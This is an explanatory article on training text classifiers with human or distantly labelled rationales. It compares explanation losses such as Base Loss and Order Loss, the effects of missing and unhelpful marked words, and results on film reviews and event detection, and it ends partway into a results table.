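# Training on noisy, incomplete or distantly labelled explanations

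## Training a classifier on explanations as well as labels

A text classifier sorts pieces of text into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or toxic and harmless online comments. Developers usually build one by supervised learning. They collect examples, have people label each with the correct category, and adjust the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels. A label doesn't show why it is correct, so some developers add a second annotation that marks the parts of each example that justify the label, and train the model on both.

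Researchers call the marked parts a rationale. The term goes back to *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), one of whom highlighted the telling phrases in 1,800 film reviews. In an image, the rationale is a region. Marking rationales by hand requires a person to read every example, so much of the later research uses distantly labelled rationales instead. A general rule or a word list produces these automatically, and nobody checks them example by example.

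*Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between expert and distantly labelled explanations with one sentence, labelled positive. The sentence begins "Painful to watch, but viewers willing to take a chance will be rewarded" and goes on to praise two "accomplished and riveting" performances. An expert marked five words and graded the contribution of each. Two words matched a sentiment lexicon, a list of words with strongly positive or negative meanings.

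| Word | Expert's grade | Word list |
|---|---|---|
| Painful | 0.1 | marked |
| but | 0.7 | not marked |
| rewarded | 0.6 | not marked |
| accomplished | 0.6 | not marked |
| riveting | 0.9 | marked |

The list marked "riveting", the strongest clue in the sentence, but gave the same weight to "Painful", which suggests the wrong label. It left out "but", which signals the change in sentiment and is unlikely to be in any list of emotional words. Huang and colleagues call the missing evidence "insufficiency" and the equal treatment of strong and weak clues "indiscrimination".

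### Attribution and salience

A rationale records what a person or a rule has marked as evidence. To train a model on it, developers also need to measure what the model relied on. An attribution method is any procedure that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the model's output. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, formally define an attribution as a vector a = (a₁, …, aₙ) with one score for each part of the input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), for a model f that turns x into a probability between 0 and 1.

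There are two common ways to get the scores. Sampling methods such as LIME hide random parts of the input, record how the output changes, and fit a simple model to the results. Gradient methods use calculus to find how sensitive the output is to each part. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, note that sampling works on any model but needs more computation, and that chance variation in the samples can distort the explanation. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, timed both on newsgroup posts and measured 2.59 seconds per explanation for LIME against about half a millisecond for the gradient. Training requires fresh attributions for every annotated example on every pass through the data, which is practical with gradients but usually too slow with LIME.

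Huang and colleagues use the plainest gradient method. A neural network represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers (300 of them in their sentiment model). For the i-th word, with embedding xᵢ, they compute

$$g_i = \left\| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right\|_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_i = \frac{g_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j}$$

The derivative in the first formula measures how much the output f would change if each number in the embedding changed very slightly. The L1 norm, written with double bars, adds up the absolute values of those derivatives. The second formula divides this sum by the total for the whole sentence to give the word's salience sᵢ, its share of the model's sensitivity. If the words of a four-word sentence had g values of 6, 2, 1 and 1, their saliences would be 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

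The saliences in a sentence always sum to 1, so training that raises one word's share must lower the share of others. The norm drops the signs, so a high salience shows only that the output is sensitive to the word, not which category the word pushes towards. Ross and colleagues point out that gradients can shrink almost to zero for examples far from the model's decision boundary, even for features that matter, so a small gradient is weak evidence that a word is unimportant.

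### The joint objective

Training with rationales means minimising a sum of two penalties:

$$L_{\text{joint}} = L_c(\mathbf{x}, y) + \lambda\, L_a(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{z})$$

The first, L_c, is the ordinary classification loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label y. The second, L_a, is the explanation loss, which penalizes disagreement between the model's attributions s and the rationale z. The rationale holds a 1 for each marked word and a 0 for each unmarked one. Huang and colleagues omit L_a for any sentence without marks, so developers can use a dataset in which only some examples have rationales. After training, the model receives only the text.

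The number λ sets how heavily the loss counts disagreement with the rationale relative to a wrong answer. At zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training. When Ross and colleagues set λ far too high, the classification loss became negligible beside the other term and their model did no better than random guessing. People usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out examples, but these often contain the same misleading patterns as the training set, and then a model that exploits those patterns scores best. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the two terms are about equal in size, and they found that missing this balance by a factor of ten did little harm. The value of λ does not carry over from one method to another. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, while Liu and Avci used a million in their main experiment, because the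 two explanation losses have different scales.

A larger λ increases agreement with the rationale but does not necessarily improve accuracy. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) trained a hate-speech classifier on human highlights and varied λ from 0 to 100. It used attention weights, which govern how much a transformer draws on each word, as attributions. Over that range of λ, the score for overlap between the attention weights and the highlights rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while classification performance stayed roughly flat.

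### Reasons for adding the second term

The oldest argument is that explanations reduce the amount of data a classifier needs. Zaidan and colleagues describe a credit-assignment problem in which any of the hundreds of words in a long review could be responsible for its label, and a learning algorithm needs many examples to work out which ones were. Highlights narrow the search. Zaidan and colleagues made copies of each review with a highlighted phrase deleted, and required the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. They used this constraint rather than an explanation loss as such. At their largest training size, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting took three of their four annotators roughly twice as long as labelling alone, and the fourth more than four times as long.

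Whether annotators should spend that time labelling more examples instead depends on how many labelled examples they already have. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text*, compared the two uses on cancer pathology reports. Starting from 87,252 labelled reports, they added 96,679 rationales marked by specialists, and the accuracy of their baseline model rose from 0.885 to 0.888. Adding the same number of newly labelled reports instead raised it to 0.903. The comparison somewhat disadvantages rationales, because Metzner and colleagues fed each one in as a separate document, averaging about 14 words against nearly 600 for a report. However, word-level supervision had performed even worse in their preliminary trials. These results are a good reason for a project with tens of thousands of labelled documents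 to spend any further annotation time on labels.

Rationales may be worth collecting even when they save no labour, because they can guard against shortcuts, which are patterns that go with the label in the training data but fail elsewhere. Teso and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies a husky as a wolf because there is snow behind it, and snow is common in the training pictures of wolves. More labelled pictures of the same kind would only strengthen the error.

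Ross and colleagues deliberately added a shortcut to a standard set of handwritten digits by putting a small grey square in a corner of each image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, while the same network scored 96% on ordinary digits. When they marked the squares as irrelevant and penalised sensitivity to them, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary digits. They knew exactly where the shortcut was, which is rare outside an experiment.

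If rationales do steer a model away from such patterns, it should also do better on out-of-domain data, meaning test data from a different source than the training data. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) tested this in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, using a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Training on explanations raised accuracy by 0.40 percentage points on test data from the same source, by 0.84 and 0.91 points on two sets from other sources, and by 1.59 points on a set designed so that superficial rules fail. There was no gain on a fourth, very difficult set. When they shuffled the marks at random among the words, accuracy fell below that of a model trained without any, so the improvement came from where the marks were, not merely from adding a penalty.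 The gains are modest given that the explanations covered some 550,000 training examples.

### Three early explanation losses

The joint objective leaves open what should count as disagreement. Ross and colleagues had annotators mark what is *irrelevant*. With A_d = 1 for each irrelevant feature d and ŷₖ for the predicted probability of category k, their penalty for one example is

$$\sum_{d} \left( A_d\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_{k} \log \hat{y}_k \right)^2$$

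The penalty is zero when the output is not sensitive to the features marked as irrelevant. It suppresses irrelevant features instead of boosting relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be.

This suits a grey square in a corner better than it suits language. Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Learning*, objected that annotators can seldom declare a word wholly irrelevant, even a very common one, whereas they can readily point to words that support a label. Their loss applies to those supporting words:

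$$\sum_{i} \max\!\left(0,\; -Z_i \sum_{j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{i,j}}\right)$$

Zᵢ is 1 for a marked word, and the inner sum adds up the gradient over the dimensions of its embedding, this time keeping the signs. The penalty applies only if a marked word counts against the correct label. On the task of deciding whether a news sentence reports an event, the share of marked words with a positive gradient rose from 61.6% to 99.3%, and the F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) rose from 71.3 to 73.0. The constraint is loose, because a barely positive gradient satisfies it and it places no limits on unmarked words.

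Liu and Avci went further and fixed a number for each listed word to hit:

$$\sum_{i} (a_i - t_i)^2$$

Their attributions aᵢ come from Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a straight path from a blank input to the real one. They set the target tᵢ to 0 for words that name identity groups, because their toxicity classifier had learned to treat such words as insults. Training with the new loss lowered the classifier's predicted probability that "I am gay" is toxic from 0.915 to 0.141. They acknowledge that, as a side effect, the classifier also disregards an identity word when someone uses it as an insult.

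In a second experiment they set the target to 1 for a list of toxic words. Accuracy improved greatly when they trained on 1% or 5% of the data, but the advantage shrank as they added more, because the plain classifier then learned the toxic words on its own. A target of 1 cannot be right for every word at once, because Integrated Gradients scores add up to the change in the model's output between the blank input and the real one. That change is at most 1, so two toxic words in the same comment could both reach the target only if other words had negative scores. Training also took 30 minutes instead of one, or six with a coarser path.

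Most recent losses compare the whole pattern of attributions with the whole pattern of marks. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, scale the marks to sum to 1, as the attributions do, and penalise the divergence between the two distributions. They tried four attribution methods on English and mixed Hindi-English posts, and the best raised F1 by 0.02 on each.

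### Where cheap rationales come from

Few datasets have individual words marked, and hiring experts to mark them is expensive. Developers therefore derive rationales from material they already have or can get quickly. For the same reason, they use rough boxes drawn around objects in images and explanations written by language models. Four sources are common for text.

Word-list matching takes the least effort. Huang and colleagues applied it to a standard dataset of film-review sentences, using a list of the words that earlier annotators had rated most positive or most negative. Once the list exists, marking the whole dataset takes moments. But only 56.7% of training sentences received any mark, and sentences averaged 0.85 marked words out of about 19. The marks also ignore context, as with "Painful".

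For event detection, they reused existing labels. The dataset records the word that signals an event in a sentence, called the trigger, and their rule marks any word that is a trigger anywhere in the training set. The rule marked words in 88.7% of sentences, with an average of 4.66 marks in each. Some of these marks are wrong. If "fired" is a trigger in a sentence about a shooting, the rule will also mark it in a sentence about pottery. Ghaeini and colleagues had marked only the actual triggers of each sentence in the same kind of data, which avoids that error but requires a trigger label for every example.

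Written explanations are a richer source of highlights. In Stacey and colleagues' training data, crowd workers had briefly explained each sentence pair's label. One pair had a dog that swims in one sentence and sleeps in the other, and the explanation was that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. Stacey and colleagues marked every word in the pair that also appeared in its explanation, here "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". They left out very common words, which would have produced many false marks. This method lets developers reuse text written for another purpose, but it misses paraphrases and drops small words that matter, such as prepositions. The loss was slight in practice, as converted explanations improved accuracy on development data by 0.46 points, compared with 0.52 for direct highlights and 0.57 for the two together.

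Crowd highlights are the most expensive of the four because someone looks at each example. They cost less than expert highlights but are less consistent. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an agreement of 0.49 between the three people who highlighted each post in HateXplain, a widely used hate-speech dataset, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Developers then have to merge the highlights, either by keeping the words that a majority chose, keeping every word that anyone chose, or grading each word by how many people chose it. The choice affects the classifier. With one training method, Muscato and colleagues obtained an F1 of 0.682 when they kept the majority's words and 0.662 when they kept every word that anyone chose.

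Much of the disagreement may be about how much to mark. Zaidan and colleagues' four annotators averaged between 5 and 11 highlights per film review. Of the highlights made by the annotator who marked the least, 80% overlapped with one made by the annotator who marked the most. In the other direction, the overlap was only 40%.

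## How missing words and unhelpful words mislead training

A word list determines which words count as evidence before anyone reads the sentence. This causes two kinds of error in the marks, and a common form of explanation loss passes both on to the model.

### The two faults

An insufficient rationale leaves out words needed for the right decision. Huang and colleagues call each of these words a potential important non-rationale, or PIN. In the review sentence that begins "Painful to watch", the PINs are "but", "rewarded" and "accomplished".

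Indiscrimination means treating every marked word as equally important, including words that do not help in this example. An unhelpful marked word is called a non-important rationale (NoIR). "Painful" is a nearly pure example because the expert graded its contribution at only 0.1.

Both terms describe a word in one particular sentence. "Painful" is on the list because it is a good clue in most reviews that contain it. Deleting it would remove a NoIR here but create PINs in many other reviews, so developers can't fix the problem by removing words from the list.

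Developers face a similar trade-off when they merge highlights from several people. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) compared two versions of the HateXplain rationales, one with every word that any annotator highlighted and one with only the words that all of them did. The wider version mostly helped classifiers more. Muscato and colleagues, however, got better results with the words that most annotators highlighted than with every highlighted word. The two groups used different training methods, so the three options can't be ranked from their results, but the results fit the idea that strict merging creates PINs and loose merging creates NoIRs.

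Both faults are in the marks, not the class labels, so they affect training through the explanation loss rather than the classification loss. The "Painful" sentence, for example, is correctly labelled positive. A model can classify every training sentence correctly and still have a large explanation loss, so a search for mislabelled examples would not find these errors.

Insufficiency is also different from a low score on the measure called sufficiency, despite the name. To compute sufficiency, researchers delete everything except the marked words and record how the model's confidence changes:

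$$\text{suff}(x) = f(x) - f(r)$$

Here f is the probability of the chosen class, usually the correct one, x is the full text and r is the marked words alone. A score of zero means that the model is as confident with the marked words alone as with the full text. A positive score means that the other words raise its confidence, and a negative score means that they lower it. In one of Kamp and colleagues' examples, a model was more confident that a review was positive when given only "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the full sentence.

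A rationale's sufficiency score depends on the model as well as on the marked words. A complete rationale can score poorly if the model relies on a shortcut outside those words. Kamp and colleagues got positive scores across their tasks with the language model BERT, but negative scores overall with its successor ModernBERT. They also found that the score was a poor guide to which rationales would improve a classifier.

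### Base Loss

Huang and colleagues use the name Base Loss for a simple explanation loss that takes the marks at face value. It assumes that every marked word contributes equally and that no other word contributes at all. For a sentence with k marked words,

$$L_{\text{base}} = \sum_{i:\,z_i=1}\left(s_i-\frac{1}{k}\right)^2$$

where sᵢ is the salience of word i and zᵢ is 1 for a marked word. It resembles the loss in Liu and Avci's toxic-word experiment, which also set targets for listed words only, but made each target 1 instead of dividing 1 between them.

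The sum has no term for unmarked words, but the loss still penalizes the model for using them. The saliences in a sentence sum to 1, and the loss is zero only when each of the k marked words has a salience of 1/k, which leaves none for the other words.

A little algebra separates the effects of the two faults. If M is the combined salience of the marked words, then

$$L_{\text{base}} = \frac{(1-M)^2}{k} + \sum_{i:\,z_i=1}\left(s_i-\frac{M}{k}\right)^2$$

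The first part penalises salience on all unmarked words, including PINs. The second penalises differences in salience among the marked words, including the difference between a strong clue and a NoIR. In a sentence with only one marked word, the second part is always zero, so the penalty can harm only unmarked words.

Suppose a partly trained model has the saliences below for the "Painful" sentence. The last column gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each word's salience.

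| Word | Marked? | Salience | Salience at zero loss | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful | yes | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.8 |
| riveting | yes | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.2 |
| but | no | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| rewarded | no | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| all others | no | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is (0.10 − 0.50)² + (0.40 − 0.50)² = 0.17. Of this, 0.125 comes from the half of the salience that lies on unmarked words, and 0.045 comes from the difference in salience between "Painful" and "riveting".

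For a marked word, the derivative is 2(sᵢ − 1/k). Training moves salience in the opposite direction to the derivative, so it pushes "Painful" up four times as hard as "riveting", which the expert graded far higher. The push is proportional to how far a marked word's salience falls below 1/k, so the marked word with the least salience always gets the strongest upward push, even if the model has correctly learned to disregard it.

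Because salience has no sign, the model can also satisfy the loss by treating "Painful" as stronger evidence of a *negative* review, which makes the correct label harder to predict.

Training still affects unmarked words, despite their zeros in the table, because raising one share lowers the others. When the gradient sizes gᵢ in the sentence add up to 1, the derivatives with respect to the gᵢ themselves are −0.64 for "Painful", −0.04 for "riveting" and +0.16 for every unmarked word. Training therefore increases the model's sensitivity to "Painful", barely changes it for "riveting", and reduces it for the rest. The derivative is the same for "but" as for "the", since nothing in the loss distinguishes a PIN from a filler word.

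Other explanation losses have similar targets but penalise words differently. Nguyen and Nguyen (2018), in *Who is Killed by Police*, trained a model to find the names of people killed by police in news text, using lists of words similar to "police" and "killing" to guide its attention. Their loss sums squared differences from the target over all words, so it penalises unmarked words directly. Applied to the saliences above, with a target of zero for unmarked words, it would add a derivative of +0.6 for "but" and +0.3 for "rewarded". It would therefore push down hardest on the unmarked word with the highest salience. Nguyen and Nguyen did, however, soften the target by sharing it with the neighbours of each listed word.

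Like Base Loss, the divergence that Qureshi and colleagues minimise has no term for unmarked words, but it penalises low salience on marked words much more heavily. With two equally weighted marks, its derivative is −0.5/sᵢ, or −5 for "Painful" and −1.25 for "riveting". If the salience of "Painful" fell to 0.01, the derivative would be −50, whereas that of Base Loss never falls below −1 in a sentence with two marks. Qureshi and colleagues used human rationales, which should mark words as unhelpful as "Painful" less often than a word list does.

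### Salience during training

Huang and colleagues studied the effects of Base Loss on ACE-2005, an event-detection dataset in which the model must decide whether a given word is a trigger. During training, they tracked the average salience of two groups of words whose importance they knew from the dataset's annotations.

The first group was event arguments, the people, places and things involved in an event. The rule that marks known triggers does not mark words for being arguments. Under Base Loss, the arguments' salience fell during training to a low level, far below that under Order Loss, an alternative that only requires marked words to outrank the others.

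An event's arguments can help a model identify the event. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Argument Information to Improve Event Detection via Supervised Attention Mechanisms*, give the example "Mohamad fired Anwar, his former protege". The word "fired" could mean a shooting or a dismissal, and "former protege" shows that it means a dismissal. They tested the value of arguments on a harder version of the task, in which the model also names the type of event. F1 was 65.0 with ordinary attention, 68.8 when they divided attention equally among all the named entities in the context, and 72.5 when they restricted it to the arguments. The last figure is an upper limit, because the model received the correct arguments at test time.

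In a more realistic version, Liu and colleagues trained the model to find the arguments itself. Their target gave equal attention to every argument and none to other words, as Base Loss does for marked words. F1 still rose from 65.0 to 70.8, so equal shares can work well when people have marked the evidence separately for each event. A looser target that gave some attention to neighbouring words did better, at 71.7.

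The second group was the true triggers, the words that signal an event in their own sentence. Under Base Loss, their average salience rose quickly at first and overtook the average for all marked words. It then declined, and after about 1,500 training steps it was approaching that average. The model had begun to separate the true triggers from the false marks, but further training undid much of that separation.

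For example, suppose the rule has marked five words in a 20-word sentence, and only one of them is a true trigger. Base Loss sets a target of 0.2 for each of the five marked words.

- A model that spreads its salience evenly, at 0.05 per word, has a loss of 5 × (0.05 − 0.2)² = 0.11.
- A model that gives the true trigger 0.6 and each false mark 0.05 has a loss of (0.6 − 0.2)² + 4 × (0.05 − 0.2)² = 0.25.

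The second model identifies the right word, but its loss is more than twice as large. The derivative for the trigger is now +0.8, so training lowers its salience. The derivative for each of the four falsely marked words is −0.3, so training raises theirs. Unmarked words may gain some of the trigger's lost salience for a time, but they lose it again as the marked words approach equal shares.

Early in training, raising the salience of the true trigger reduces both losses in the joint objective, because the trigger helps classification and its salience is still below its target. Once its salience passes the target, raising it further reduces only the classification loss. The remaining explanation loss comes from salience on unmarked words and from differences in salience among marked words. Where those differences are justified, the model can reduce this loss further only by copying the errors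 in the marks. It then over-fits to the labels, matching its training targets more closely while becoming worse at telling which words matter.

Training follows a similar sequence when the class labels contain mistakes. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) describes networks that first learn the correct pattern, even for many mislabelled examples, and later memorise the wrong labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports measurements of both phases with 20% of labels corrupted. After five passes through the data, the network predicted the true class for 96.3% of the corrupted examples. It began memorising the wrong labels after 10 to 12 passes and had memorised at least 96% of them after 200.

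Networks don't always learn correct labels before wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found the reverse order when each update used the whole dataset. Huang and colleagues used batches of 256 on ACE-2005, so this exception probably doesn't apply to their curves.

The comparison is also limited because a word list, unlike randomly corrupted class labels, makes the same mistake every time. A network has to memorise random errors one by one, but it can learn the list's errors as a pattern and repeat them on new sentences. Checking agreement with the list on held-out data would therefore not reveal the over-fitting. Huang and colleagues could see it only because ACE-2005 separately labels the true triggers and arguments.

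The faults in the rationales seem to have cancelled most of the benefit of training on them, without making the classifier worse than one trained without rationales. Base Loss scored an F1 of 0.705 on ACE-2005, compared with 0.698 for the same network without rationales, and its accuracy on the film reviews was 0.851, compared with 0.847. These gains are small, though at least as large as the standard deviation across five runs.

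Changes in salience also don't prove that the model uses different evidence. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers with losses that constrain attributions. The share of attribution on the correct object rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but average accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Some of the decline that Huang and colleagues saw may likewise be a change in the gradients more than in what the model relies on.

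### When the classification loss counteracts the pressure

If a PIN is really necessary, taking salience away from it should make predictions worse, and the classification loss should rise. A simplified calculation shows when that is enough to protect the PIN. Suppose that moving salience from the unmarked words to "Painful" raises the classification loss by c for each unit moved. The explanation loss favours the move with a strength of 2λ(1/k − s), where s is the current salience of "Painful". The two balance when

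$$s = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{c}{2\lambda}$$

With k = 2 and c = 0.2, the balance at λ = 0.25 is 0.10, so the salience of "Painful" stays at its value in the table. The balance rises to 0.40 at λ = 1 and to 0.49, almost the full target, at λ = 10. The calculation assumes training can adjust salience directly in one sentence, but in reality all sentences share the same parameters. It still shows that the classification loss can limit the damage when λ is small but has little effect when λ is large.

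The value of c also changes during training. *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024) explains that the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, depends on the gap between the predicted probability and the label. This gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01 as the predicted probability of the correct class rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The gradient of Base Loss doesn't shrink as predictions improve. If c in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.02 while λ stays at 1, the balance for "Painful" moves from 0.40 to 0.49, as it would if λ had risen tenfold. This could explain why the true triggers in ACE-2005 lost salience only later in training, though Huang and colleagues did not test it.

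Losing a clue may do little harm from the start if the text contains several adequate ones. Ross and colleagues built a set of tiny images that a model could classify using either the corner pixels or the top row. Ordinary training always led to the corner rule. When they penalised sensitivity to the corners, the model switched to the other rule, and 50 annotated images (0.2% of the dataset) were enough if every batch included some of them. Performance fell to the level of random guessing only when they penalised both rules. Losing one PIN in a long review full of praise would similarly do little harm. The classification loss protects a PIN best when no marked word can replace it, as with "but" in a sentence where the marked words point in opposite directions.

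The share of marked words also affects the pressure. In the film-review dataset, Huang and colleagues' word list marked about 4% of the words, while the rationales Kamp and colleagues used, derived from people's ratings of phrases, marked 46%. In a 19-word sentence, that is roughly one marked word or nine. If the salience starts out evenly spread, Base Loss is about 0.90 with one marked word and 0.03 with nine.

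At the same λ, the explanation loss is initially about 29 times larger for the sparsely marked sentence. Cross-entropy for an undecided two-class model is 0.69, so Ross and colleagues' rule of balancing the two terms gives a λ of about 0.8 for one mark and about 22 for nine. A single λ can't suit both, so when the number of marks varies across a dataset, the sentences with the fewest will tend to influence the model most through the explanation loss. These sentences are also the most likely to contain PINs. Denser marks reduce this influence, but they make a NoIR more likely, and each additional mark lowers the target for the strongest clue.

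Sentences with no marks offer some protection, because the model can still learn the value of "but" from them. These sentences are far more common in the film reviews than in ACE-2005.

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, analyse the general trade-off mathematically. They consider a learner that must keep its average explanation loss below a limit τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the resulting classifier h satisfies

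$$\text{err}(h) \le \text{err}(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon}) + 2R_n(H_{\tau+\varepsilon}) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The first term on the right is the error of the best classifier that meets a slightly stricter limit. R_n measures how flexible the remaining set of classifiers is when there are n labelled examples, and ε accounts for checking the explanations on only a sample. A strict limit reduces this flexibility and therefore the risk of fitting chance patterns, but if τ is too small, it can exclude every good classifier. In the "Painful" example, a model that needs the saliences in the table has an explanation loss of 0.17, so requiring near-zero loss throughout the data would exclude it.

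The terms that depend on n normally shrink with more labelled data, but the error caused by excluding good classifiers does not. Imperfect marks should therefore help most when labels are scarce. Liu and Avci's results fit this, since the benefit of their toxic-word list shrank as they added training data. The benefit may have shrunk partly because they chose λ = 100,000 using 1% of the data and kept it for every larger amount.

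In *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of λ. They trained a network on film reviews with human rationales and measured its accuracy on two other review collections. The best setting, λ = 0.05, raised accuracy from 74.3% to 78.4% on one and from 60.7% to 63.2% on the other. Accuracy declined as they increased λ further and dropped sharply above 0.25. They concluded that the model had over-fitted to the rationales.

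Their loss penalises attributions outside the marks but doesn't require equal shares within them, so indiscrimination can't be the cause. Insufficiency could be, although removing marks did much less harm in their tests than adding wrong ones. A simpler possibility is that the explanation loss became so dominant that the network no longer learned the task properly. Above 0.25, agreement between the model's attributions and the rationales on held-out reviews also got worse, which would be odd if the model had merely learned to follow the marks too closely.

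## Requiring labelled words only to outrank the rest

Base Loss reaches zero only when the marked words share all the salience equally, which rationales collected at low cost seldom justify. Huang and colleagues designed Order Loss, which only requires marked words to be more salient than unmarked ones. Unmarked words can keep some salience, and marked words can differ from one another. Order Loss is mainly meant to protect potentially important non-rationale words (PINs).

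### From pairs of words to one formula

The starting point is a condition on every pair of a marked word i and an unmarked word j:

$$s_i > s_j$$

A sentence of n words with k marks has k(n − k) pairs of a marked and an unmarked word. The "Painful" sentence has 24 words and two marks, which makes 44 pairs. A 600-word document with ten marks would have 5,900.

Most of these comparisons are redundant. If a marked word is more salient than the most salient unmarked word, it must be more salient than all the other unmarked words too. One condition per marked word is therefore enough:

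$$s_i > \max_{j:\,z_j=0} s_j$$

This reduces the 44 conditions to two.

A loss could penalise the difference between the two sides, but the size of the penalty would then depend on the length of the text. Suppose a marked word has a salience of 0.10 and the top unmarked word has 0.30. The squared difference is 0.04. In a text ten times as long, the same words might have saliences of 0.01 and 0.03, and the squared difference would be only 0.0004. The order is just as wrong, but the penalty is a hundred times smaller, so it would be hard to find a λ that suits both texts. Huang and colleagues therefore divide one salience by the other, which gives a ratio of one third in both cases. The condition becomes a ratio greater than 1, and the loss is

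$$L_{\text{order}} = \sum_{i:\,z_i=1}\left(\min\left(\frac{s_i}{\max_{j:\,z_j=0} s_j}-1,\; 0\right)\right)^2$$

The min function removes the penalty for any marked word that already outranks every unmarked one. For other marked words, the penalty rises towards 1 as their salience falls towards zero. The loss for a sentence therefore cannot exceed k.

The table applies the formula to the partly trained model from the previous section. It also shows one of the many salience patterns that would bring the loss to zero.

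| Word | Marked? | Salience | Derivative of Order Loss | Example with zero loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful | yes | 0.10 | −4.4 | 0.26 |
| riveting | yes | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| but | no | 0.30 | +1.5 | 0.25 |
| rewarded | no | 0.15 | 0 | 0.14 |
| all others | no | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The most salient unmarked word is "but". "Riveting" already outranks it and adds nothing to the loss. "Painful" has a third of the salience of "but" and adds (0.10/0.30 − 1)², or about 0.44, which is the whole loss.

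The zeros in the derivative column matter more here than they did for Base Loss. When the formula divides one salience by another, the sentence total cancels out, leaving only the ratio of the two gradient sizes. Order Loss therefore does not directly affect the model's sensitivity to "rewarded" or "accomplished", whereas Base Loss reduces its sensitivity to every unmarked word.

Order Loss pushes down only one unmarked word, "but", which is the most important PIN in the sentence. This will be common, because the classification loss tends to raise the salience of useful words, marked or not. However, Order Loss stops pushing as soon as the order is right. In the last column of the table, "but" still has a salience of 0.25, and the unmarked words together have 0.44. Base Loss for the same pattern would be about 0.10, and it would keep falling until the unmarked words had no salience left.

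The salience a PIN can keep is still limited. When the loss is zero, each of the k marked words has at least as much salience as the top unmarked word. The salience of these k + 1 words adds up to at most 1, so the top unmarked word can have at most 1/(k + 1). The limit for a clue the rule missed therefore falls as the rule marks more words, from a half with one marked word to a third with two and a sixth with five.

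### Unhelpful marked words

Order Loss partly corrects indiscrimination, because it doesn't require marked words to have equal salience. In the earlier example of a 20-word sentence with five marked words, the true trigger has a salience of 0.6 and the four falsely marked words have 0.05 each. Base Loss is 0.25 and pushes the trigger's salience down, while Order Loss is zero as long as no unmarked word has a salience above 0.05.

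This requirement causes problems when an unmarked word matters. Suppose one unmarked word in that sentence is an event argument with a salience of 0.10. Each false mark now has half the argument's salience and adds 0.25 to the loss, for a total of 1. Training can reduce this loss only by raising the salience of the false marks or lowering that of the argument, and either change makes the model worse at telling which words matter.

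The "Painful" sentence has the same problem. If a model's saliences were proportional to the expert's grades, "Painful" would have one seventh the salience of "but", and Order Loss would be 0.73. The partly trained model's loss is 0.44, so Order Loss penalises the model that agrees with the expert more. Base Loss does too, at 0.25 against 0.17. Huang and colleagues designed a separate loss for NoIRs, which has no further effect once the marked words have enough salience in total.

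Order Loss can also be too weak. A model that spreads its salience evenly over a sentence has an Order Loss of zero, because every ratio is 1. Base Loss for the same model would be about 0.90 on a 19-word sentence with one marked word. Order Loss therefore can't teach a model that a marked word is important, because it only corrects the model when an unmarked word has higher salience than a marked one.

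### Tests on film reviews and news events

Huang and colleagues tested Order Loss on two tasks. The first used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains 10,662 film-review sentences rated from very negative to very positive. They removed the neutral sentences and sorted the rest into positive and negative, which left 6,920 for training, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing.

The second task was event detection on ACE-2005, with 14,849 sentences for training, 836 for validation and 672 for testing. More than 97.5% of words are not triggers, so a model that labelled every word a non-trigger would be highly accurate. The researchers therefore reported only F1 for this task.

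The marks came from the word list and the trigger rule described earlier, which make different kinds of errors. The reviews averaged only 0.85 marked words per sentence, so missing evidence was the main problem. ACE-2005 averaged 4.66, which left more room for false marks.

The classifier was a small convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring words. It had 200 filters, with 50 each for runs of two, three, four and five words, and an attention layer that combined the results. Its inputs were GloVe vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context. For ACE-2005, the input also included 50 numbers for each word's entity type, based on the dataset's own labels.

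For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained the same network with Ghaeini and colleagues' positive-gradient loss and with Liu and Avci's target of 1. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Training | SST accuracy | SST F1 | ACE-2005 F1 |
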